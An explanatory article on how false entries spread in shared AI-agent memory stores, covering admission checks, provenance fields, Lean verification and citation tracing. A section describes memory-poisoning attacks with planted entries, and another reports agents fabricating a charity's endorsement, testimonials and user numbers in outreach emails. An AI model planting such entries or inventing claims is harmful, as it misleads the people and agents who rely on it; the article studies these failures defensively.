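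Suppose a store starts with 10 entries, agents write to it for 150 steps and the team can add 15 grounded entries. If all 15 come first, they multiply the false share by 10/11, 11/12 and so on up to 24/25. The product is 10/25, or 0.40, so a store that was 90% false becomes 36% false. If all 15 come last, the store already has about 145 entries, and the product is 145/160, or 0.91. If they are spread evenly, a smooth approximation gives (160/10)^(−15/150), or 0.76, though the figure is 0.72 if the first comes at the first step. These figures include only the dilution from the grounded entries themselves, not their effect on what later agents write after reading them.

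Chen and colleagues tested the three schedules with 5, 15 and 45 grounded entries, in 15 runs each. Without any grounded entries, 47% of the stores ended up with mostly false entries.

| When the grounded entries came | Calculated factor for 15 | Mostly false with 5 | With 15 | With 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Spread evenly | 0.76 | 27% | 33% | 20% |
| Last | 0.91 | 40% | 40% | 47% |

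The measured rates follow the calculated order. With 15 grounded entries, placing them early prevented four of the seven bad outcomes, spacing them evenly prevented two, and placing them late prevented one. The gaps are smaller than expected from the factors, partly because one model went wrong under every schedule and another under none. Adding 45 grounded entries at the end did no better than adding none, while adding five at the beginning more than halved the number of bad outcomes.

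With 15 runs per cell, one run changes a rate by almost seven percentage points, and an accidental rerun of part of the experiment changed two of the rates by that much. The percentages also come from the three original topics, which were unusually favourable. The ranking of the schedules is more reliable. Chen and colleagues later did another 1,980 runs on 44 topics with 45, 75 and 120 grounded entries, and early placement did best and late placement worst with each number of entries. Two of their other predictions were wrong. Early placement helped less than they had expected, and the difference between schedules grew with the number of grounded entries, although they had predicted it would shrink.

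For a team with limited checks, this favours checking the first few entries on a new topic over auditing a large store later. A late check can still be used to find and withdraw a false entry, whereas in these runs the grounded entries could only dilute the false ones.

### A majority check, a reminder and source labels

Chen and colleagues tried three other interventions. The first was a simple admission check that accepted an answer only if it agreed with most of the entries the agent had just read. For all five models, the check helped or made no difference when the store started mostly true, but hurt or made no difference when it started mostly false, because it then rejected correct answers and let the false one through. On seven further topics, three models' stores ended up on average 73%, 75% and 93% false without the check. With it, all three averages were about 99.4%, and even the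 model that had done most to correct its store could no longer do so.

This was the weakest kind of consistency check, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that richer ones would fail in the same way. But a check that compares a new entry only with the existing store can't correct a false majority in that store. Correcting one requires evidence from outside the store.

The second intervention reminded the agent of its previous answer and removed one of the eight entries to make room. When the entries were mostly true at the start, this helped or made no difference for four of the five models on two topics, and for three of the five on the third. When they were mostly false at the start, it had no consistent effect.

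The third added a provenance label to each entry, showing where it came from. Chen and colleagues predicted that these labels would reduce the false share in mostly false stores, but they did so for only two of the five models. One model's copy rate fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%. The researchers then varied how well the labels matched the truth. The final share of false entries was lowest when the labels matched the truth and highest when they went against it. Stores with randomly assigned labels ended 86% false, above the 66% midpoint that might have been expected if uninformative labels were neutral.

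In this loop, the agent learned little from knowing that it had written an entry itself, since its own answers were right about as often as the entries it had read. A label recording that someone ran a test is more useful, if the test took place and is relevant to the claim.

### Ranked retrieval

In all of these experiments, agents read random entries on the right topic, whereas most stores return the entries that best match a query. Chen and colleagues also tested two models on ten topics with entries ranked by the similarity of their embeddings. When one entry in ten was false at the start, the share of stores that ended mostly false fell from 53% with random entries to 3% with ranked ones, although the researchers had predicted a rise. When nine in ten were false at the start, the share rose from 93% to 100%.

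The ranking did not separate true entries from false ones, because a query about a company's revenue matches the right figure and the wrong one almost equally well. Two other ranking methods failed in the same way. The ranking also kept returning the same entries. In one check, the agent received an identical set of eight on all 59 consecutive steps. The agents did not read the new answers added to a store, so the store stayed close to how it had begun. In further runs from a mostly true start, the researchers fixed some of the eight places and filled the rest at random. With no places fixed, 45% of the stores ended mostly false, compared with 15% with four fixed, 20% with six and 0% with all eight.

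The copy rates and percentages in the earlier tables therefore apply to random reading, and a team should measure these figures in its own store with its own search method. Ranking probably makes the first entries on a topic matter even more, since later corrections may go unread.

### Many different writers

The agent in these experiments read only a starting set and its own earlier answers. Chen and colleagues did not test a store with several writers, so the following is an inference from the model.

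With several writers, C is the average of their copy rates, weighted by how much each one writes. Suppose gemma-3-27b and qwen3-8b write equally often and each reads eight entries, six of them false. Their copy rates are then 10% and 88%, so C is 49%. If qwen3-8b wrote nine entries for every one from gemma-3-27b, C would be 80%, so a careful agent does little to protect the store if it seldom writes.

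Some agents may check their answers against the outside world. If a share g of all new entries is grounded in this way, and therefore true, the expected change in f becomes ((1 − g)C − f)/(n + 1). Since C cannot exceed 1, f tends to fall whenever it is above 1 − g. For example, if one new entry in ten is grounded, the store cannot stay more than 90% false indefinitely. This guarantee is weak, because a false majority can still persist below that level. It becomes stronger if agents also give grounded entries more weight.

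Using models from different companies may help less than it seems to. In the test on nine topics, the five models came from several developers but all ended on the same side of each topic, so a mixed group might still share the same mistake. A group of 150 agents can also write 150 entries in one turn each, while a single agent would need 150 turns, so the period in which a grounded entry has the most effect could pass within minutes. Agents that adopt earlier answers without adding evidence would then form a cascade.

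### Stores that allow overwriting

The ceiling and the advantage of early grounded entries both depend on entries staying in the store. *RoMeRL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory with a fixed set of slots whose contents change. One slot, for example, always holds the agent's most recent failed attempt. The software ranks stored attempts by similarity to the current task and by a usefulness score, which it updates after each task based on the result. Across three collections of agent tasks, the average score was 0.753 with this memory and 0.672 with no memory.

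According to Chen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues also analyse how many slots hold erroneous content in the long run. A much simpler model shows why a replaceable memory can have a steady state. Suppose that in each step a correct slot becomes wrong with probability a, and a wrong slot becomes correct with probability b. The share of wrong slots, p, stays constant when (1 − p)a = pb, which gives p = a/(a + b). With a = 2% and b = 8%, the memory settles at 20% wrong whether its slots were all correct or all wrong at the start. An append-only store has no comparable equilibrium, because its first entries are never removed.

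Timing also has a different effect in a store with ten slots. A grounded entry that replaces a randomly chosen one cuts the false share by a tenth on average, whether it arrives at step 1 or step 140. Fifteen of them multiply the share by 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. But later writes can remove grounded entries too, so the ones added last are the most likely to survive. The false share also has no ceiling, because an agent can overwrite the last true entry. If that happens and agents have no evidence except the store, b is zero and the store stays false. The steady state at 20% depends on outside correction, such as the task results that *RoMeRL* uses.

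*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) compares the two designs for memories shared among different users' agents. On a benchmark called MemoryCode, agents scored lower with append-only memory than with memory they could edit and merge. In the configuration without shared memories, the difference was 2.00 points (p = 0.002). The append-only pool also filled with entries that largely repeated one another's words. But the comparison changed two things at once, because the append-only version also extracted new entries without looking at the existing ones. That alone could have produced many of the repetitions. The redundancy count also doesn't show which entries were false.

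### Model collapse in training

Researchers had studied a similar loop in training before agents had shared stores. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline of generative models trained repeatedly on their own output. Each round of training loses some information about the real data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the effect in *Nature* in 2024, and it raised concern that AI-written text on the web would spoil the training of future models.

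Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites later work in which the final model was still worse than one trained on real data alone, because so much of the accumulated data was synthetic.

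An append-only store also accumulates its entries, but this does not protect it in the same way. Training averages over a whole collection that includes the original real data in every round, whereas an agent reads a handful of entries and may miss the only true one. In Chen and colleagues' main test, no true entry ever left a store, yet almost four in five stores still ended up with mostly false entries.

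## What an entry should record, and how to check it before others read it

In an append-only store, the first few entries on a topic influence the outcome more than most later entries. These early entries need to include enough information for a reader to judge them, and a person or program should check them before other agents reason from them. By default, agents often write a short summary that gives the conclusion and little else.

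### What summaries leave out

The agents in the AI Village regularly write such summaries. Kozobarich explains that after 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent condenses it. The next session starts from the condensed version, which may keep the facts but lose the doubts and the reasoning. One of the agents, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote, "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

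Within a session, an agent that notices a mismatch can look at the log of its actions. After several rounds of condensing, a line such as "I checked the document thoroughly" may be all that remains. A later agent can't tell from that line what the check involved or whether it found anything odd.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows one false claim through the Village's notes and emails. The agents had built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and they offered it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Tens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 was telling charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Its notes contained both the rejection and the claim of validation, with nothing to connect them. A link from the claim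 to Heifer's email would have let the agent compare the two in one step.

Invented data can be mistaken for fact in the same way. When OpenAI's o3 got stuck while creating a Twitter account, it made up a name and a password, and for a personal website it made up a person, Alex Doe. Such values are harmless as long as the notes mark them as invented, but once a summary drops the mark, a later agent has no reason to doubt them. Tekofsky looked for cases in which agents invented placeholder data and then lost track of the fact that it was invented. o3 did this a lot and the other agents did not have the habit, though the article gives no counts. A simple precaution is to put the warning inside the value, as in "PLACEHOLDER-Alex-Doe", so that an agent that copies the value is likely to copy the warning too.

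### The fields of an entry

To let another agent judge it, an entry should contain the claim, the evidence, the method that produced the evidence, the conditions in which the claim holds, a level of confidence, the author and model, the dependencies (earlier entries it was derived from) and a date for checking it again. The table shows a sample entry about an invented payment service that behaves like Stripe in the earlier example. The status code 429 in such an entry is the usual one for refusing a client that has sent too many requests.

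| Field | Poor entry | Better entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The payment service returns 200 when it refuses requests. | Version 4 of the service answers refused requests with status 200 and puts the error in the body of the reply. |
| Evidence | Verified. | Log of 500 requests sent in 20 seconds: 212 replies had status 200 with an error in the body, and none had status 429. |
| Method | Missing | One run of the attached script. |
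| Conditions | Missing | Test server, free account. Not tried on the live server. |
| Confidence | Missing | High for the test server, moderate for the live one. |
| Author and model | Missing | Payments team's agent, running on Claude Opus 5, 3 September 2026. |
| Dependencies | Missing | None. |
| Recheck | Missing | 2 December 2026, or when version 5 appears. |

Suppose a second agent now sees the live server reply with 429. If it has read only the poor entry, it will see a contradiction and may discard a correct finding. The better entry covers only the test server, so the two observations don't conflict. The agent can also rerun the script. If the model that wrote the entry turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, the team can use the recorded model name to find everything else it wrote.

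Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, proposes a similar format for cq, Mozilla AI's store of faults and fixes. The format divides a finding into a one-line summary, a fuller explanation and a recommended action. An agent can scan the summaries and open only the entries it needs, so long entries take up less of its context. Other fields record the relevant programming languages, how many times the entry has been confirmed and by how many organisations, and who approved it. An entry's confidence rating can also drop automatically if nobody confirms it for 90 days.

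However, the sample entry in Wilson's draft has no separate place for the test or its output. Its "evidence" block contains only counts, dates, a severity rating and a confidence figure, and its provenance block identifies the proposer and the approvers but no model. A writer could include the missing details in the explanation, but a careless one might leave them out.

### Rules that come back

An entry can have every field filled in and still record a false conclusion. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) question whether agents should store general conclusions at all. They distinguish between the record of an attempt, which they call a trajectory, and the rules an agent infers from such records. A trajectory lists the agent's actions and observations, and the store keeps it with the result.

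A wrong rule can mislead any agent that retrieves it. It can also get back into the store, even after someone deletes it, through what Wang and colleagues call error reproduction. Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen follows a rule to search the cabinets before using the microwave. The search is pointless, but the agent eventually heats its egg, and the store records the whole attempt, including the search, as a success. An agent that later looks for lessons in successful attempts may conclude that searching the cabinets is part of the method and add the rule to the store again.

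The researchers split the risk in one round of rule-writing into three probabilities. The agent reads at least one record made under a faulty rule with probability q. If it does, it writes a faulty rule with probability α, and the store then admits that rule with probability η. All three happen with probability qαη. If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, the result is 10%. An admission check that reduced η to 0.1 would lower that to 2%, though the misleading records would remain.

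Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but not the rules. For each new task, the software retrieves records of similar tasks, five by default, and uses them in one of four ways. It can give them to the agent unchanged, extract patterns of action from successes, work out an overall strategy from successes, or derive warnings mainly from failures. The agent follows the resulting advice once, and the software then deletes the advice.

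The software chooses among the four by looking up past results on similar tasks and giving each option the score r + c√(ln N / n), where r is the option's average reward, weighted towards similar and recent tasks, N is the number of results it looked up, and n is how many of them used that option. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty for any extra model call. The second term favours options with few trials. In a constructed example with N = 10 and c = 0.5, warnings from failures had an average reward of 0.65 over two trials, so their score was 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19, the highest of the four.

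Wang and colleagues tested three models with freely available weights on simulated household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. Each system practised for ten rounds of 50 tasks and then attempted tasks outside the practice set. Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of these, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type. Agents that stored only records succeeded on 53.5%, those that stored only rules on 49.0%, and those that stored both on 49.3%. Adding rules to the records therefore lowered the average success rate. Anti-Persistence also used slightly fewer model calls than the others. The paper's figures average 9.3 calls per task, against 9.5 for records alone.

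A more direct test changed only whether the software deleted its advice or stored it for later. Deleting it was better in all four cases, by 28.0 and 12.3 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout and by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen3-Coder-Next. With three runs per case, the 3.3-point difference could be noise, but the 28-point difference is unlikely to be.

The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. Difficult tasks could explain both flags, though, and the paper gives no group sizes. In another small test, GPT-5.5 wrote correct and incorrect rules in advance, and a different model attempted 30 tasks under each condition. It succeeded on 40% with the correct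 rules, 20% with the incorrect rules and 23% with no rules. It completed about one fewer task with the incorrect rules than with none, so the immediate harm was small in this case.

In the main comparisons, agents read only their own experience, and every record came with a reliable verdict of success or failure. In a store of legal opinions or market forecasts, such verdicts would be missing or late, and raw records might be no safer than rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding all rules also means losing the good ones. A shared store can keep each conclusion together with its evidence, so that a later agent can work out the rule again for its own case.

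### An audit that saved records made possible

Saved evidence also lets people correct a conclusion long after an agent filed it. *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a template for research wikis that builds on Karpathy's pattern. In one case, two researchers used the template while developing a program that reads company websites and answers a fixed set of 20 questions. Two experiments had reported answers to all of them.

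In a later experiment, one of the researchers noticed that an answer gave "Prior knowledge" as its source, although it should have come from the website, so the researcher re-examined the earlier results. The program's measure of success had counted every reply as an answer, including replies such as "not visible on this page". Only 14 answers in one experiment and 12 in the other were based on evidence. After correcting the measure and rerunning both experiments, the researcher got 18 evidence-based answers in each.

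The wiki had kept the reply to every question, so the researcher could find the fault without repeating anything. If the entries had contained only "20/20", there would have been nothing to audit. The program stopped exploring a site once it seemed to have learned enough, so the inflated count had also made it stop too early. With the corrected count, it extracted 54 concepts from one site instead of 16. The audit searched for phrases that express doubt, so it could have missed an answer that the model drew from its training and stated with confidence.

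Saboia Moreira and Sweet see this as one case of a wider problem, in which agents file projections as if they were measurements. Their template gives agents a checklist to complete before saving a page. Every number must come from the output of a script that actually ran, and the page must name the data and scope behind it. Agents must also file negative results, and each log entry names a person and the agent that person used. But agents check their own work and can misjudge it. The researchers claim only that the procedure makes such errors visible and correctable, and they have not compared it with other ways of keeping notes.

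### Kinds of admission check

An admission check happens before other agents can use an entry, while an audit happens when they may already have used it. Researchers have mostly studied the possible checks separately, so the comparison below relies partly on reasoning rather than on direct evidence.

| Check | Cost per entry | What it covers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code or a benchmark | Low, once a test exists | Software and anything else with a score | The test measures the wrong thing |
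| Formal proof | High to write, low to verify | Mathematics and some software | The formal statement differs from the claim in words |
| Comparison with the cited source | Low to moderate | Claims that rest on a document | The source is itself wrong |
| Review by another model | Low | Almost any text | The reviewer accepts a plausible error or shares the writer's |
| Agreement among samples | Several times the cost of one answer | Questions with a short, definite answer | The model repeats one mistake |
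| Human approval | High | Whatever the reviewer knows well | Too many entries for careful reading |

Running code is the most useful of these for everyday work, as long as the test is separate from the entry. Some of the programs behind AgentRxiv's papers printed invented accuracies, and running them again would only produce more invented numbers, so the checker needs its own questions and its own way of counting right answers.

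Comparing an entry with its source works well when the dispute is about what a document contains. A reader who opened Heifer's two emails would have seen at once that they were rejections. The check can't help if the document is wrong, or if the entry rests on an experiment that nobody wrote up.

Having another model review every entry is practical. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new rule before an agent could store it, and success on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, a better system, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Both results come from one model on one set of tasks, and the researchers had no data on how much the results would vary between runs.

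Agreement among samples means asking a model the same question several times and accepting the answer it gives most often. If each answer is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time. If each answer is right only 40% of the time and the wrong answers are all the same, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes a model's most common answer come out more often, whether or not it is correct. Repeated samples from one model also tend to share their errors, so the gain in the first case is usually smaller than calculated.

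### How much a check removes

Suppose agents submit 1,000 entries, 10% of which are false, and a check stops 80% of the false entries and 5% of the true ones. It admits 20 false entries and 855 true ones, so the share of false entries falls from 10% to 2.3%. It also rejects 125 entries, 45 of which are true, so it makes sense to set rejected entries aside for a second look instead of deleting them.

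A check that stops a fraction d of false entries and a fraction r of true ones multiplies the odds that an entry is false by (1 − d)/(1 − r). In the example this is 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. The share of false entries in the store still depends on their share before the check. If half of the 1,000 entries were false, the same check would leave 100 false ones among 575, or 17%.

A second check with the same rates would reduce the 20 false entries to 4, among about 816, if the two checks make independent mistakes. If both use the same model, the second may pass most of the same 20. Combining different kinds of check, such as a test run and a comparison with the source, is therefore more promising than repeating one.

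A good check can also reverse a rise in a store's share of false entries. In Chen and colleagues' main test, stores began 90% false, and at gemma-3-27b's copy rates the next entry had about a 94% chance of being false. The check above admits 20% of false entries and 95% of true ones, so 77% of admitted entries would be false (0.94 × 0.20 divided by 0.94 × 0.20 + 0.06 × 0.95). Because 77% is below the starting 90%, the store's false share would tend to fall. This only works if the check uses evidence from outside the store, since a check for agreement with existing entries would admit false entries that match the majority.

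### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematics has the strictest admission check, because a computer can verify a complete proof. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, an author writes the definitions, the statement and the argument in formal notation, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows. Lean's community library, mathlib, is a shared store of proofs checked this way. New proofs use earlier results by name, so the dependencies are explicit. If someone changes an earlier result, the software reports which later proofs no longer work. People also review each contribution before it enters the library.

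In 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated mathematics both with and without complete formal checking. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. People used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and Quartz (2026) reports that none of the ten proofs contained a "sorry".

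The October release was much larger and less uniform, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results appeared without full verification. The two figures may not count the same things.

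OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derived manuscripts used. The company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and clarifying which results depended on which. Fakti.bg reports that an internal OpenAI audit found the problems, whereas Infobae later credited outside experts.

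None of these accounts mentions whether the three manuscripts had Lean proofs, so the episode is not a clean comparison of checked and unchecked work. However, a complete Lean proof could not have contained the faulty step. The figure of 17 out of 722 counts only what people found within a day, so it is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

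Human review was slow by comparison. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, one of which had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. An agent store could likewise admit verified entries at once and keep the rest separate until someone checks them.

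After a proof passes a formal check, mathematicians still have to assess the result's assumptions and significance, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out. They also have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in words. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative. Lean's checker will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never below 0, even though this is false for ordinary subtraction.

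Formalising an argument can take less time than finding it. Mint reports that, by OpenAI's figures, a model took about 88 hours to develop a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Formalising and verifying it took another 17. But this approach only suits claims that have a precise mathematical form, and most entries in a company's store don't have one.

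### Levels of approval in cq

For everyday entries, a store can make the check stricter when more agents will read the entry. *Colloquy (cq)* (Wilson and Nissani, 2026) describes this approach with three levels: private, organisational and public. In May 2026, the first two existed and the public level was still planned.

At the private level, an agent can save a finding on the developer's own machine straight away. The developer can also ask the agent to look back over a session for lessons, then accept or reject each candidate it lists. At the next level, the agents of a team or organisation share a server, and the organisation is responsible for its own review. In Wilson's proposal, a person approves each entry that moves up to this level. A contributor could then nominate an entry for the public commons, where automatic filters would check for personal data, hidden instructions and poor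 quality before a human reviewer decided whether to publish it. Users could flag a published entry, and repeated flags could lead to its removal.

An organisation that nominates an entry keeps it in its own store, so it loses nothing if the reviewers reject it. The reviewers can also merge several nominations into one broader entry. In Wilson's example, three organisations each report trouble with repeated payment notifications, and a reviewer writes one general rule about handling duplicates.

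Generalising an entry in this way can remove the conditions that made it true. In another of Wilson's examples, a company's agents discover that an internal service for scoring risk needs 15 seconds to respond during batch processing, although its documented limit is 5. Twelve agents in four teams confirm this. Before the nomination, an agent removes the company's details, and the entry becomes a warning that internal services may need three times their documented limit at busy times. Wilson presents this as a success, but all 12 confirmations concerned one service, and none supports the general version. A reviewer who sees only that version can't tell this. The contributor should therefore also submit the original conditions and evidence, and the count of confirmations should reset to zero when the claim becomes broader.

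Confirmations and flags raise or lower an entry's confidence score, but cq's search does not use that score to rank entries. Wilson and Nissani calculate relevance as 0.55J + 0.15(L + F + P). J is the number of topic tags that the query and entry share, divided by the number of different tags across both. L, F and P are each 1 if the programming language, framework or pattern matches, and 0 otherwise. If a query has the tags "api" and "payments", and an entry has those two plus "error-handling", J is 2/3. If the language and pattern also match but the framework does not, the entry scores 0.67, and a false entry with the same tags, language and pattern would get the same score.

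The agent is supposed to consider the confidence score when it reads the results. Wilson and Nissani hope this will offer mild protection but do not claim their safeguards are sufficient. They plan to put sound and corrupted entries in a closed test store and observe how often agents retrieve the corrupted ones and what they do with them.

### Planted entries

Wilson and Nissani also have to prepare for entries that someone plants to influence the agents that read them. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attempts against several agents and models. The planted text reached an agent's memory in 98% of attempts on average, and agents acted on it about 60% of the time. *MemPoison* (2026) reports tests of ten agents without defences. They answered 91% to 97% of questions correctly when nobody had interfered with their memory, but planted entries moved their answers towards the attacker's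 goal in 55% to 67% of cases. Material from another agent or a tool did more damage than material from the user. This is a particular concern for a shared store, where most entries an agent reads come from other agents.

The danger also depends on the model and the memory software. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), one combination retrieved the planted entry every time, but the agent then acted as the attacker intended in only 15% of cases. With a different model, the same memory software retrieved the entry 72% of the time, and the attack succeeded in 46% of cases. A team that measures only how often agents retrieve a planted entry could misjudge which system is safer.

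Rewriting material before storing it appeared to help. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, the two systems that did this preserved planted text less often than the others. Agents using one of them, ExpeL, acted on the planted text in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, the lowest range in the test. But rewriting can strip doubts and conditions from legitimate entries, so a store that relies on it should keep the original where a checker can find it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against hidden instructions only partly protect stored memories, and that agents that save and retrieve material freely are more exposed, although the same habits help them on long tasks.

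In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, recommends recording where each entry came from, giving it an expiry date, scanning it when it passes between agents and isolating it quickly if it proves corrupt. He also advises keeping an agent's own instructions separate from stored text. These are sensible precautions, but the interview doesn't include measurements of how well they work. Wilson and Nissani plan to let contributors sign entries cryptographically, which would help trace a planted entry to its source but wouldn't show whether its claim is true.

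A filter that works well against honest mistakes may also do badly against someone who keeps trying. If it stops 80% of planted entries and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Two ideas in Wilson's proposal address this. The system could flag contributors who submit unusually many entries on one subject, and it could make new claims hard to add while keeping existing ones easy to confirm.

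## Citing earlier entries and counting independent support

An admission check covers one entry at a time. When several entries make the same claim, a reader also needs to know whether they rest on several pieces of evidence or on one. Careful citations let the reader find out, but careless citations can make a claim look well supported when nobody has any evidence for it.

### What a citation should do

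*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) describes three functions of citations in science: showing that earlier work exists and supports a claim, letting readers trace a finding to its data and methods, and giving credit. Credit matters less in a store of AI conclusions, but citations there can also show which claims share an origin. If entries B and C both cite entry A and add no new observations, the three entries amount to one piece of evidence.

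An agent should cite both the entry it read and the evidence behind that entry. If an agent repeats a conclusion from a note about a test and cites only the note, a reader has to trace the conclusion back through earlier notes one at a time. If it cites only the test log, which it never opened, the reader will assume it examined the log. The citation should also point to a particular claim, not just to a long document. *Micropublications* proposes a format for biomedical papers in which authors cite individual claims, so readers can trace each one back to the data and methods.

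In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay distinguishes ghost references, which point to works that do not exist, from unfaithful citations, which point to real works that do not support the claim. Software can prevent almost all ghost references within a store. In a method Tay describes, the database gives every passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier after a claim. An ordinary program then confirms that the identifier belongs to a passage the model received and replaces it with the full reference. The model therefore cannot invent a title or an author in the reference, but it can still cite a real passage for a claim it does not support.

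### How a refusal became an endorsement

Tekofsky describes how the AI Village agents' claim that Heifer International had validated their benefits tool started with a misreading and grew. The agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built the tool, and all the Claude agents promoted it to charities by email. Over two weeks, they wrote about 300 emails for this goal and another one, but they invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

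Heifer's two refusals came from different representatives, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 correctly interpreted the reply it received. The reply to Sonnet 4.5 said only that Heifer could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex, but Sonnet 4.5 concluded from this polite answer that Heifer's staff must have read and reviewed the tool.

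Sonnet 4.5 reported this supposed validation to the other agents and called it "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of something. The claims in the emails became steadily stronger. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had tested its loading speed, although another agent, o3, had run that test. At one point it credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and added one or two other charities that were supposedly about to join. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.

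Opus 4.1 first combined the refusal it had received with Sonnet 4.5's "social proof", and it claimed global deployment only in later emails. The software included the agent's notes in every prompt. Those notes contained both the refusal and the false claim, so the agent had the correct information each time it wrote.

GPT-5's few emails followed the same pattern, so five agents had now claimed some form of approval from Heifer. Their only evidence was Sonnet 4.5's misreading of one email, and two different people had refused. An agent that counted how many colleagues made the claim would have accepted it.

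Tekofsky looked for signs of intent to deceive and found no stated intention to lie in the agents' written reasoning. She avoids calling the claims lies and suggests that the agents held two contradictory beliefs without noticing. However, the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced an email, so the lack of a stated intention does not rule out an intent to deceive.

The shared misreading was not the only cause either. When the agents later promoted a puzzle game, they had no false claim to start from, but most of their emails still departed from the facts, typically after the first five or ten. Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game. Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials and user numbers, and in its reasoning it wrote only that such numbers would demonstrate relevance. Agents that write to persuade apparently exaggerate even without a store, though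 not all of them do. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, and all were truthful.

### Tracing an error to the agent that made it

Requiring citations does not solve the problem if the citations are wrong. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three deep research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a long report with citations. The systems were NVIDIA's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

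The tracing begins with a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but lacks one that supports it. A language model, GPT-5 mini, reads everything the orchestrator received and copies out the passages that support the sentence. There are then four possible errors:

- The passages do not fully support the sentence, so the orchestrator made at least part of it up. Hirsch and colleagues call this a hallucination.
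- The passages support the sentence, but the orchestrator relied on some that had no citation.
- The passages have citations, but the orchestrator left them all out.
- The orchestrator kept some citations, but not enough to support the whole sentence.

If the model finds any of these, it attributes the error to the orchestrator. If it finds none, it applies the same test to the agent that wrote the supporting passage. The tracing ends when an agent fails the test or when the trail reaches an original web page. The table shows the results for 20 research questions.

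| System | Citation recall (share of claims that their citations support) | Errors from orchestrator | From reporter | From researcher | From searcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | no such agent | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | no such agent | 0% | 0% |

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and the other 30% were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, nearly all of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and some reports cited internal notes that readers could not open. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attributed it to a source. TrajectoryKit uses a small model for every role. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference, but they did not test TrajectoryKit with a stronger model.

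The method tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator because it works backward from the end and stops at the first failure. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. When Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors in which the orchestrator was the last agent to go wrong, and it may leave out earlier errors in the same sentences.

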